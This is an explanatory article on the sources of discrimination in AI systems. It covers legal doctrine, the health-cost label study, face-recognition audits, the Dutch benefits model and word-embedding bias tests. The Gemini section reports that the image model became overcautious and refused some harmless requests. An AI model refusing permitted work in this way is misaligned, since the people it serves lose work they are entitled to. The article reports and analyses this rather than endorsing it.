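# Where discrimination by AI systems comes from: designers' choices, data absorbed from the public, and optimal decisions that conflict with fairness

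## What discrimination by an AI system means and where it can enter

Discrimination by AI systems, often called algorithmic discrimination, occurs when software treats people worse because of their race, sex, age, disability or origin. The software may score loan applicants, rank job candidates, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, or answer questions. Some of the harm is allocative, meaning that members of a group lose jobs, loans or other resources. Some is representational, meaning that a system stereotypes or demeans a group without denying its members resources, as when a language model treats any nurse as a woman.

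One common account traces discrimination by AI systems to three sources. The first is the design choices developers make about what the system should aim at, which records it learns from, where the cut-off lies, how to test it and, for a chatbot, what its written instructions are. The second is absorbed public data. The system learns from text, clicks, ratings and conversations that the public produces, and it picks up people's prejudices along with everything else. The third is an optimal-choice conflict, which occurs when the decision that scores best on the system's objective treats a group in a way that norms of fairness forbid. Every system has an objective, which is the quantity that somebody built it or told it to maximise, such as profit, accuracy or successful hires.

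A remedy for one source of discrimination may not fix another. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, imagine two colleagues with what looks like the same problem. A medical researcher finds that a model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves, because it had been trained on too few women. A co-worker finds that a model for rating job applicants marks women down. He also adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes, because the model had learned from ratings given by people and the added data contained more ratings of the same kind.

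### The legal vocabulary

Many of the terms used to describe discrimination by AI systems come from US discrimination law. A protected attribute is a characteristic that the law restricts people from basing decisions on. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Later federal and state laws added age, pregnancy, disability, genetic information and sexual orientation, as Barocas notes in *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute. A postcode in a segregated city is a clue to race, and a degree from a women's college is a very good clue to sex, so deleting the race and sex columns from a dataset does not remove that information from it. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group. If 10 of every 100 borrowers in one group default and 20 of every 100 in another,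 the base rates of default are 10% and 20%.

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the two forms of discrimination that courts distinguish. Disparate treatment is a decision that treats someone less favourably than people in a similar situation because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact is a neutral-looking policy or practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, though an employer or lender may still be able to justify it legally.

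The leading case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with performing the job. The lower courts found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the requirements. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the employment statute. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes the three steps of a case in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying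 an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule to decide whether a gap between groups is large enough to investigate. The rule comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted jointly with three other agencies. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example* describes an employer that selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 50 women, which gives rates of 0.40 and 0.60. Four-fifths of 0.60 is 0.48, so the men's rate of 0.40 is evidence of adverse impact on men.

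The rule is a rough screen, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. Suppose an employer selects 2 of 5 men and 3 of 5 women. The ratio of the two rates is about 0.67, the same as in the university's example, but selecting one more man would have closed the gap, and the agencies may disregard a difference based on such small numbers. Now suppose an automated screen passes 50% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 45% of 10,000 from another. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the rule, but chance would almost never produce a five-point difference in samples that large. Such a gap can still count against the employer if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and automated screening routinely produces samples of that size. An employer whose ratio fails the rule can still justify the procedure by validating it, for instance with data showing that its scores predict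 important elements of job performance.

The rule may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so press employers to make decisions by race. It interprets disparate impact as only a means of detecting probable intentional discrimination. The guidelines were still in force at that date. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, but no final rule had appeared when the National Law Review described the plan. The disparate impact provisions remain in the statute, and Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that they cover AI screening. The EEOC had discussed how the existing requirements apply to such tools in *Title VII and AI* (2023).

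### Unequal outcomes and wrongful ones

The legal dispute reflects a broader distinction between unequal outcomes and wrongful ones. Groups can have unequal selection rates without anyone being wronged. The guidelines give the example of an employer whose special recruiting programme draws in an unusual pool of minority or female candidates, and their selection rate falls for that reason alone. A decision can also be wrongful when there is no inequality between groups. Schwartz and colleagues point out that an applicant may do badly on an automated assessment because of a disability and lose a job they could have done. That applicant may have a claim under US disability law even if disabled applicants as a group score as well as everyone else.

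Measuring discrimination also requires choosing which outcome to compare. COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict reoffending, became notorious for wrongly marking Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. That complaint is about false alarms. Someone could instead complain about the share of each group that the program marks as high-risk, and a developer could address either complaint without addressing the other.

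People disagree about what makes an inequality wrong. Barocas finds two principles behind the charges against data mining, the search for predictive patterns in large datasets. Under procedural fairness, a decision is wrong if prejudice, bias or error affected how it was made. Under distributive justice, a result can be wrong because it deepens inequality, even if nobody was prejudiced and nothing was inaccurate. People who hold only the procedural principle will find little to object to in an accurate model that refuses loans to one group more often.

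### Following a lending model from start to finish

Suppose a bank wants software to approve or refuse loans, the running example in Suresh and Guttag. The team must first turn "good customer" into something it can measure. It chooses an objective, such as fewer defaults or more profit, and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The label might be whether a past customer repaid or whether a loan officer approved the application. This choice matters because approval is an officer's opinion rather than something the borrower did, and a model that learns to predict it will reproduce whatever prejudice the officers had. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the EEOC that reasonable people can define a "good" employee in many ways, and that each definition can weigh more or less heavily on protected groups. The same is true of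 definitions of a "good" borrower.

The team next chooses whose records to use. It could draw them from everyone in the state, from people with credit cards, or from people who have applied for loans before, and each choice leaves somebody out. People the bank refused in the past have no repayment history for the model to learn from. Even a perfectly representative sample contains few members of a small group, so predictions for that group tend to be less reliable.

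The team then selects inputs such as income, debts and occupation, and simplifies them, perhaps by grouping dozens of medical specialities as "physician". Coarse inputs can suit most applicants but misjudge the rest. Barocas and Selbst give the example of employers who rely on the reputation of a candidate's university. Members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so these employers overlook capable people in those groups more often. More detailed information would correct the error but costs more money. An employer who minimises costs may knowingly keep the cruder measure, and the design choice then becomes an optimal decision that conflicts with fairness.

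The team then trains the model, perhaps using 600 of 1,000 past customers to fit it, 100 to compare versions and 300 for a final test. Fitting means adjusting the model to make the average gap between its predictions and the labels as small as possible. If postcodes improve the predictions, fitting gives them weight, even if they stand in for race and nobody on the team has thought about race. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker judges individuals by group averages because the averages improve prediction. A fitted model can do this using only proxies for group membership.

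Overall test accuracy can hide poor results for a small group. If a model is right for 95% of a group that makes up nine-tenths of customers and for 65% of the remaining tenth, its overall accuracy is still 92%. Suresh and Guttag report a similar problem with tests of commercial face-analysis software. Images of dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common test collections, so the software's very poor results on such faces hardly affected its scores.

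The model outputs a repayment probability *p* between 0 and 1, and the bank has to choose a threshold for approving loans. Suppose the bank earns £1 on a repaid loan for every £9 it loses on a default. The expected gain is then *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 9, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.9, so 0.9 is the most profitable threshold. If one group has a higher default rate than another, this threshold will usually approve a smaller share of that group, even if every score is correct. The conflict between optimal decisions and fairness is easiest to see at this stage.

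Last, discrimination can enter through how people use the system, including for purposes it wasn't designed for. Several US jurisdictions adopted risk scores to help with decisions about release before trial, and some courts have since consulted such scores when deciding how long a sentence should be. Staff may also defer to a score too readily, or consider it only when it confirms what they already thought.

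### Following a language model

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is first pretrained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. This is the stage at which it absorbs the most public data. Researchers saw the effect of such data years ago in word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. Embeddings trained on text from a given decade reproduced that decade's biases, placing "nurse" close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. Developers also make design choices during pretraining when they select sites and languages and filter out what they do not want. Optimal decisions can conflict with fairness here too. If most nurses in the collection are women, training rewards the model for guessing "she" as a nurse's pronoun, because that guess is most often right.

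The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the model to behave as they want. Commonly, people or other models compare its answers using written guidelines, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The guidelines are a design choice, but the raters' own tastes also influence the judgements. If a company also trains on its users' approval or disapproval of answers, the public influences the model a second time.

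After training, written instructions still shape what the model does. A company that deploys it can set an objective in text placed before every conversation. An employer might tell the model to rank applicants by how likely they are to stay for two years. The applications contain names, addresses and gaps in employment, all of which can serve as proxies, and a capable model may use them if they help predict who will stay. The employer's instruction is equivalent to choosing a label or a threshold, though no developer made that choice.

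Many assistants also keep a memory of past conversations and later supply parts of it to the model. A user who mentions a pregnancy in March may then get different career advice in June. All three sources can contribute to this difference, because the user provided the information, the developer decided to retain it, and an objective such as user satisfaction may favour tailoring the answer to it.

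### Four published classifications

Researchers have sorted the origins of bias in several other ways. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed the oldest of the four best-known schemes in 1996, before machine learning was widespread. They described three kinds of bias. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers' attitudes. Technical bias comes from the limits of hardware, software and formal rules. Emergent bias appears only when a system is in use. One of their examples of emergent bias is a cash machine with elaborate written instructions in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read.

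Twenty years later, Barocas and Selbst (2014) followed the steps of data mining instead in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which the *California Law Review* published in final form in 2016. They traced discrimination to the choice of target variable (the label), the training data, the selection of features (the inputs), proxies, and masking, the deliberate use of innocent-looking inputs to hide an intention to discriminate. They regarded masking as rare and argued that discrimination is almost always an unintended product of the process.

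Suresh and Guttag also trace the life of a model and identify seven sources of bias. Historical bias exists when the world itself is unequal, even if the data describe it perfectly. Representation bias means the data contain too few examples of some group. Measurement bias arises when inputs or labels are poor proxies for what the developers care about, as arrests are for crime where police watch some neighbourhoods more closely. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups that need different ones. Learning bias arises when the training objective widens gaps in performance. Evaluation bias occurs when the test data do not resemble the people the system will be used on. Deployment bias occurs when people use the system for a purpose other than the one it was built for.

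The NIST guide, by Schwartz and colleagues, divides bias into just three categories. Systemic bias comes from institutional practices, statistical bias from unrepresentative samples and modelling errors, and human bias from the mental shortcuts of the people who build and use the system.

The table shows roughly how these categories fall under the three-way account. Several of them straddle a boundary.

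| Classification | Design choices | Absorbed public data | Optimal-choice conflict | Outside all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Designers' preexisting bias; some technical bias | Society's preexisting bias | No category | Other technical bias; emergent bias |
| Barocas and Selbst | Target variable; feature selection; masking | Training data | Proxies | Some gaps in training data |
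| Suresh and Guttag | Measurement, aggregation, learning and evaluation bias | Historical bias; some representation bias | Some historical and learning bias | Deployment bias |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Developers' human bias; some statistical bias | Systemic bias in datasets | No category | Users' human bias; other statistical bias |

The optimal-choice column has the fewest entries because most of these schemes treat bias as a mistake, and an accurate, profitable decision is hard to classify as one. The clearest exception is Barocas and Selbst's testimony, which divides discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". It puts proxies in the second group because such a model has detected a real difference in how a useful trait is distributed. Barocas's earlier survey of the public debate is even closer to the three-way account. It separates conscious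 intent to disadvantage a group, avoidable errors in the process, and the unwelcome effects of distinguishing between people more accurately. The last is nearly the same as an optimal-choice conflict. The other two do not correspond to designers' choices and absorbed data, since a careless choice of label and a set of records that reflects prejudice would both count as errors in the process.

The three-way account has gaps of its own. Employers' appraisal files fit it awkwardly because managers wrote them, not the public. They count as data absorbed from the public only in the loose sense that the prejudice came from outside the design team. The account also has no natural place for technical limits. Methods that stop a model from revealing personal details in its training data, or that shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, tend to reduce its accuracy most for groups with few examples, even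 when the developers are careful and the records contain no prejudice. Finally, the account leaves out decisions to use a system in a setting for which nobody designed it, such as a court's decision to use a pre-trial risk score in sentencing. The court makes that decision after the developers have finished their work.

### Why the sources are hard to keep apart

Discrimination can enter an AI system through the data people choose to train it on. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs widely used to train and test image recognition, drew about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it was markedly worse at recognising a bridegroom when the photograph came from Pakistan or India. Both the supply of pictures on the web and the choices of the people who gathered them are to blame.

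A loan decision is optimal only for a stated goal, which someone also has to choose. A bank that maximises repayment will approve different people from one that maximises profit. But not every conflict between optimal decisions and fairness comes from a design choice. If base rates of repayment differ enough between groups, every objective a lender could reasonably adopt may produce a similar gap, in which case the developers could not have avoided it by choosing a different one. The difference in base rates usually has historical causes, often past discrimination in the society that produced the data.

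It is more useful to sort cases by what would remove the disparity, which may be a different label or test, different records, or only giving up some of the objective itself. A case's category can change as people learn more. Barocas and Selbst describe how the company Evolv built a tool to predict which employees would soon quit. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and work. Evolv knew that residential segregation could make distance a proxy for race, so it took distance out of the model. Other companies with the same purpose kept using it. When the pattern was first found, it was an unplanned conflict between the optimal choice and fairness, but once a company knew about it, keeping distance in the model was a design choice.

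## The view that designers' choices are the source

Some researchers trace discrimination mainly to developers, because data alone never determine how a model will treat people. Developers decide what the model predicts, which information it receives, how it learns and when it is good enough to release. Different decisions about the same data would distribute the model's mistakes differently among people. Hooker (2021) made a much-cited case for this view in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* while working at Google Brain, a Google AI research group.

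Hooker was answering the belief that bias in machine learning systems comes from their data. In June 2020 people shared a picture in which a program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same program would make everyone look African if it were trained on faces from Senegal. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes this as a popular position among AI researchers, who blame people or, preferably, data rather than the algorithm.

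Stinson's counterexample involves no training data. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, but hired teachers too slowly to staff every class at once. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. In US census data, 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. There was nothing to correct in the list of names, but the boards could have avoided the harm by choosing another order.

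Hooker's own argument starts from a point her opponents accept, that a model's structure, its training formula and the length of its training affect its accuracy. She argues that these choices also affect which groups bear the errors. Standard training formulas reward average accuracy, not fairness, but the choices that raise the average still change how the model treats each group. She compares training to building a house with a fixed supply of bricks, where a larger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. Cleaning the data is also harder than it sounds, because developers must know in advance which attributes will cause trouble and have reliable records of those attributes and all their proxies.

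Her evidence includes an experiment on compression, which shrinks a model so that it can run on a phone or other cheap hardware. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained models to judge whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair, then removed 95% of the models' internal weights. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the error rate rose by about half for older men, from 2.50% to roughly 3.7%, and by only 8% for younger men. The differences between men and women were less clear. The models wrongly labeled men as blond 50% more often and women 6% more often, but the rate of missed blond hair rose more for women, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both.

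Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found a similar effect in training methods that protect privacy. These methods cap how much any one example can change the model and then add random noise. Examples from small groups tend to call for the largest changes, so the cap reduces their influence most. Hooker counts both effects as results of design, rather than technical limits, because a team decides how far to compress a model and how strictly to protect privacy.

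### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best evidence that designers' choices are the source concerns the choice of label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems use to find patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study used the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, together with their medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

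Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The program did not use race as an input. Its designers trained it to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, which it did about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, such as transport and the demands of work and children, and to distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

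To isolate the label's effect, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, again leaving out race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the total-cost model, 21.0% in the avoidable-cost model and 26.7% in the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was less useful if the hospital's aim was to find costly patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for the total-cost model. However, that group had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, against 10.5% for the total-cost model.

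A larger figure from the same work, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation rather than a new label. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The manufacturer confirmed the main result in 3.7 million patients. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and this excess fell by 84% when the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost.

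This is close to a controlled test of Hooker's claim, since the patients, inputs and training method stayed the same and changing the label alone nearly doubled one group's share of places. The gap in spending came from society, but the designers chose a label that turned it into a gap in care. Most of their industry had made the same choice.

### Nationality and other inputs

Developers can also discriminate through the information they give a model. The Dutch tax administration used a risk-scoring model to decide which childcare benefit claims its staff should check by hand, and one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model learned from past claims how to score new ones, but it could use citizenship only because officials had supplied it. The administration stopped using this input in 2018. The Dutch Data Protection Authority later found that its use was unlawful and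 discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

The citizenship input was one part of a larger scandal, which brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake. Removing the input would not have softened those demands, and income or address might still have given the model part of the same information.

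An input can bias a model even if it doesn't mention a protected attribute. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These inputs are irrelevant to stroke but indicate that a person uses a lot of health care, so the model can misjudge people who seldom see a doctor.

Too many weak inputs can also make a model's predictions more lopsided than its data. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) showed that a common training method gives too much weight to mildly informative inputs when examples are scarce. If 60% of past applicants succeeded, for example, the model might predict success for 70%. Choosing inputs more carefully reduced this distortion without lowering accuracy, but the researchers also found some bias that they could not remove without making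 the model less accurate.

### Where police set the match threshold

British police use software to compare photographs of unknown suspects with a national database of custody images. The software returns possible matches that score above a threshold, and officers then inspect them. A lower threshold produces more leads and more false matches. In tests by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, published in December 2025, the software at one setting returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%.

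The Guardian reported that police chiefs had learned of the disparity in 2024 and raised the threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the chiefs restored the lower threshold the next month. The software and photographs stayed the same throughout, so the increase in unequal false matches came from the decision about the threshold. That decision traded fairness for leads, so the case could also support the view that discrimination comes from optimal decisions that conflict with fairness.

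### What Gender Shades tested

A team that never tests a model on a group may release it without knowing that it works poorly for that group. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people by sex from photographs. They assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that darker-skinned women were well represented. The programs misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

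Existing test collections could hide such a gap. One common collection included so few darker-skinned women that even a 34.7% error rate among them would have added only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test about a year later, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon's software, which the first test had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft began withdrawing its sex-guessing feature in 2022, so there are no current figures for the same set of products. The British police results show that large gaps can persist in face matching, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex.

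The companies also relied on data to fix their software. IBM built a new dataset partly from Bollywood films, according to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms*, and Google's contractors allegedly offered dark-skinned homeless people $5 gift cards to have their faces photographed. *Gender Shades* therefore supports LeCun's position as well as Hooker's. A shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training data probably caused many of the errors, and the choice of test allowed companies to sell the software without noticing them.

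### Gemini's overcorrection

Developers sometimes introduce a new bias while trying to remove an old one. In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 got some pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniform. Others complained that it refused to draw white people, though it would draw people of other races. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

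Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the next day what had gone wrong. Image generators often return a narrow range of people, and Google had tuned Gemini to show more variety for requests such as a person walking a dog. The tuning did not account for requests where variety made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not describe the tuning in detail, but users reported that Gemini added words about ethnicity and sex to their requests before drawing. OpenAI had announced a similar correction to its DALL-E 2 image generator in 2022, for requests that did not specify race or sex.

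Gemini's soldiers cannot have come from copying public data, because photographs of the German army in 1943 overwhelmingly show white men. The error came from Google's correction, which makes Gemini one of the clearest cases for the view that designers' choices are the source. Google needed a correction, though, because image generators pick up a skew from the web. Developers can correct bias with written instructions, and developers of language models also try to correct it in post-training.

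### The admissions program at St George's

An early test case for the view that designers are to blame comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began writing a program to decide which applicants should get an interview. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced British race relations law, found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988).

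Later accounts of the program differ. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* calls it "verifiably designed" to mark down women and applicants with non-European names. The penalty for a non-European name could be 15 points, and the average penalty for being a woman was three. Eticas Foundation's *St. George's Hospital Medical School racial and sexual discrimination* says the program was "trained" on past screenings and learned to discriminate from them.

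*A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial by Lowry and Macpherson in the *British Medical Journal* soon after the Commission reported, gives the most useful account of how Franglen built the program. Franglen analysed how the admissions staff made their choices, wrote the program to do the same, and modified it until, by 1979, its gradings correlated 90 to 95% with the selection panel's. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. The application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview because of their sex or origin.

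In *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020), Joe Collier, one of the two lecturers who reported the school, recalls walking past an office in November 1986 where an administrator was entering an application. Collier asked the administrator to mark the applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When the same applicant was marked as female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection because high scores were bad. The 18-point difference matches the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports.

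Each version of the story is therefore partly right. The program contained explicit penalties, but Franglen did not simply invent them. He had told an internal review that the rules came from data on earlier admissions. But "trained" suggests that a computer found the pattern by itself. According to the editorial, Franglen studied his colleagues' decisions and revised the program until it agreed with them, doing by hand what a machine learning system does automatically.

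Who gets the blame depends on which account of the program one accepts. The source is a design choice if a programmer wrote in the penalties, but absorbed prejudice if the program learned from past selectors, though in that case the prejudice came from the school's own staff rather than the public. Lowry and Macpherson take the second view, writing that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. They have some evidence, since St George's had a better record than many London schools even while it was using the program. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School.

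Someone who blames designers can accept all of this and still point to three decisions that mattered. Franglen tried to match the panel's decisions, though he could have tried to predict who would do well as a medical student. The school made an effort to supply race, which the form had left out. And the test measured agreement with the panel, so a program that copied the panel's prejudice scored better than a fairer one would have. Removing the two penalties would have been a small change to the program and would probably have helped many applicants, even if the panel's attitudes had stayed the same. But the panel was also a cause, because returning the screening to it would have brought the prejudice back.

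### Causes without intent

As Barocas and Selbst argued, developers rarely mean to build discriminatory systems. In Fortune (2023), a computer scientist admits to unknowingly building a biased head-tracking program in 1998. The program identified skin using a grid of twelve numbers, and nobody could have seen from them that it was biased. The hospital program's makers had a respectable reason to predict cost, since saving money was one of the programme's goals. It can seem unfair and unhelpful to call such people the source of a harm they neither wanted nor foresaw.

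Stinson replies that this confuses where in a system the bias arises with whether anyone deserves blame for it. A label can produce a disparity whatever its author was thinking. Blame depends on what people knew or should have known. Stinson borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is overlooking a risk that one should have seen.

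Stinson's example of negligence is a 2016 attempt by Wu and Zhang to detect "criminality" in photographs of faces. Their classifier wrongly marked more than half of the people without convictions as criminals, and they should have known the long, discredited history of such research. The Toronto school boards are a harder case, because it is not obvious that they should have expected alphabetical order to harm one ethnic group. What developers can be expected to foresee also changes with time, so one who chose cost as a health label in 2010 could plead ignorance more easily than one who makes that choice now.

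The reply shows that an unintended choice can be a cause, but not that designers' choices are the main one. If changing the label while keeping the patients the same changes the result, the label is a cause. In many cases, changing the data while keeping the design the same also changes the result, which makes the data a cause too. Hooker accepts this and describes harm as a product of both data and design. Her case for concentrating on design is largely practical. Developers can change a training method more easily than they can collect complete records of everyone's race and sex, and believing that bias is a data problem lets them treat it as somebody else's job.

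A stronger version of the view traces every disparity to a design choice, because someone always chose to use the data or to build the system at all. This is true of any outcome, so it explains little. It is more informative to identify another choice, available at the time, that would have reduced the disparity without defeating the system's purpose. Such a choice existed for the hospital label and for the Gemini correction, which needed only to recognise requests for particular historical people. Other cases are less certain because nobody has looked for an alternative, though researchers have begun to search for fairer models that are just as accurate.

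In an experiment comparing the two causes directly, Bo Cowgill, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues at Columbia University asked about 400 engineers to build models that predicted people's mathematics scores. They randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives and warnings about bias. VentureBeat's *Study suggests that AI model selection might introduce bias* reports that imbalanced data accounted for most of the bias in the predictions and that the engineers' demographics mattered less. This counts against the idea that prejudiced or careless programmers are the main problem. It is weaker evidence against Hooker's view, because the experimenters chose the task, the label and each engineer's data, which a company's development team usually chooses itself.

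## The view that data absorbed from the public is the source

Other researchers think AI systems learn to discriminate from the people whose words and behaviour they are trained on. On this view, a system that treats women or Black people worse is mostly repeating what the public has written, clicked or said, and its developers need not share the prejudice or even know about it. Supporters can point to systems whose biases closely match those that psychologists had already measured in people, which would be unlikely if the biases came from a few programmers.

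The public's prejudices can reach a system through text collected in bulk, records of past decisions, signals such as clicks and ratings, and live conversation. Developers have almost no control over what people write on the web, but they have a good deal of control over whether a chatbot learns from strangers in real time.

### Text collected in bulk

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. One popular method, GloVe, first counts how often each pair of words appears close together in a large collection of text. It then adjusts the lists until, for any two words, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives roughly the logarithm of that count, apart from a constant for each word. Words that appear near the same other words end up with similar lists. If each list is treated as a point in a space, typically with 300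 dimensions, related words lie near each other.

In a word embedding, the points for "nurse" and "doctor" are close together because both words appear near "hospital" and "patient". If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than "doctor" does, fitting the embedding also moves "nurse" closer to other words that appear near "she", such as "mother", without anyone having to program in the idea that nurses are women. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites a much-quoted result from 2016, in which an embedding paired "man" with "computer programmer" and "woman" with "homemaker".

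*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) compared such associations with people's by adapting the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words. Most people are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the reverse. An embedding has no reaction times, so the researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two words' lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

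Their Word Embedding Association Test compares two sets of target words, such as European American and African American first names, against two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each name *w* gets a score:

*s*(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to the pleasant words − average similarity of *w* to the unpleasant words

The effect size is the gap between the two sets of names, in standard deviations:

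*d* = (average *s* of the European American names − average *s* of the African American names) ÷ standard deviation of *s* across all the names

With two sets of equal size, *d* cannot exceed 2. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers calculated how often randomly regrouping the same names would produce a larger one.

Embeddings trained on web text associated flowers with pleasant words more than insects, with an effect size of 1.50, and European American names more than African American names, with an effect size of 1.41. Fewer than one in 100 million random regroupings of the names would have produced a larger gap. Young people's names were also more closely associated with pleasant words than old people's names were, with an effect size of 1.21. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words. The embeddings reproduced every psychological finding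 that the team tested.

They also contained accurate information. In a blog post about the work, Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Arvind Narayanan reports that the closeness of 50 occupation words to feminine words accurately predicted the percentage of women in each occupation in the US. He argues that an algorithm has no good way to separate such facts from prejudices, because it learns both from the same patterns of word use. *Science* published the final paper in April 2017, with "necessarily" removed from the title.

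Later researchers have qualified the results without overturning them. The test is only comparative, and *ML-EAT* (2024) shows how this can mislead. Young and old people's names were both closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, but the young names were more so. The resulting effect size of 1.21 for age wrongly suggests that old people's names are close to unpleasant words. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) points out that the test mixes prejudices that people state openly with associations they may not know they have.

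This is strong evidence that the public is the source of the associations. GloVe contains no rule about race or sex, and its designers had little opportunity to add their own opinions. Training on more text does not remove the pattern. In embeddings trained on more than 630 billion English words, "person" and "people" are closer to words for men than to words for women.

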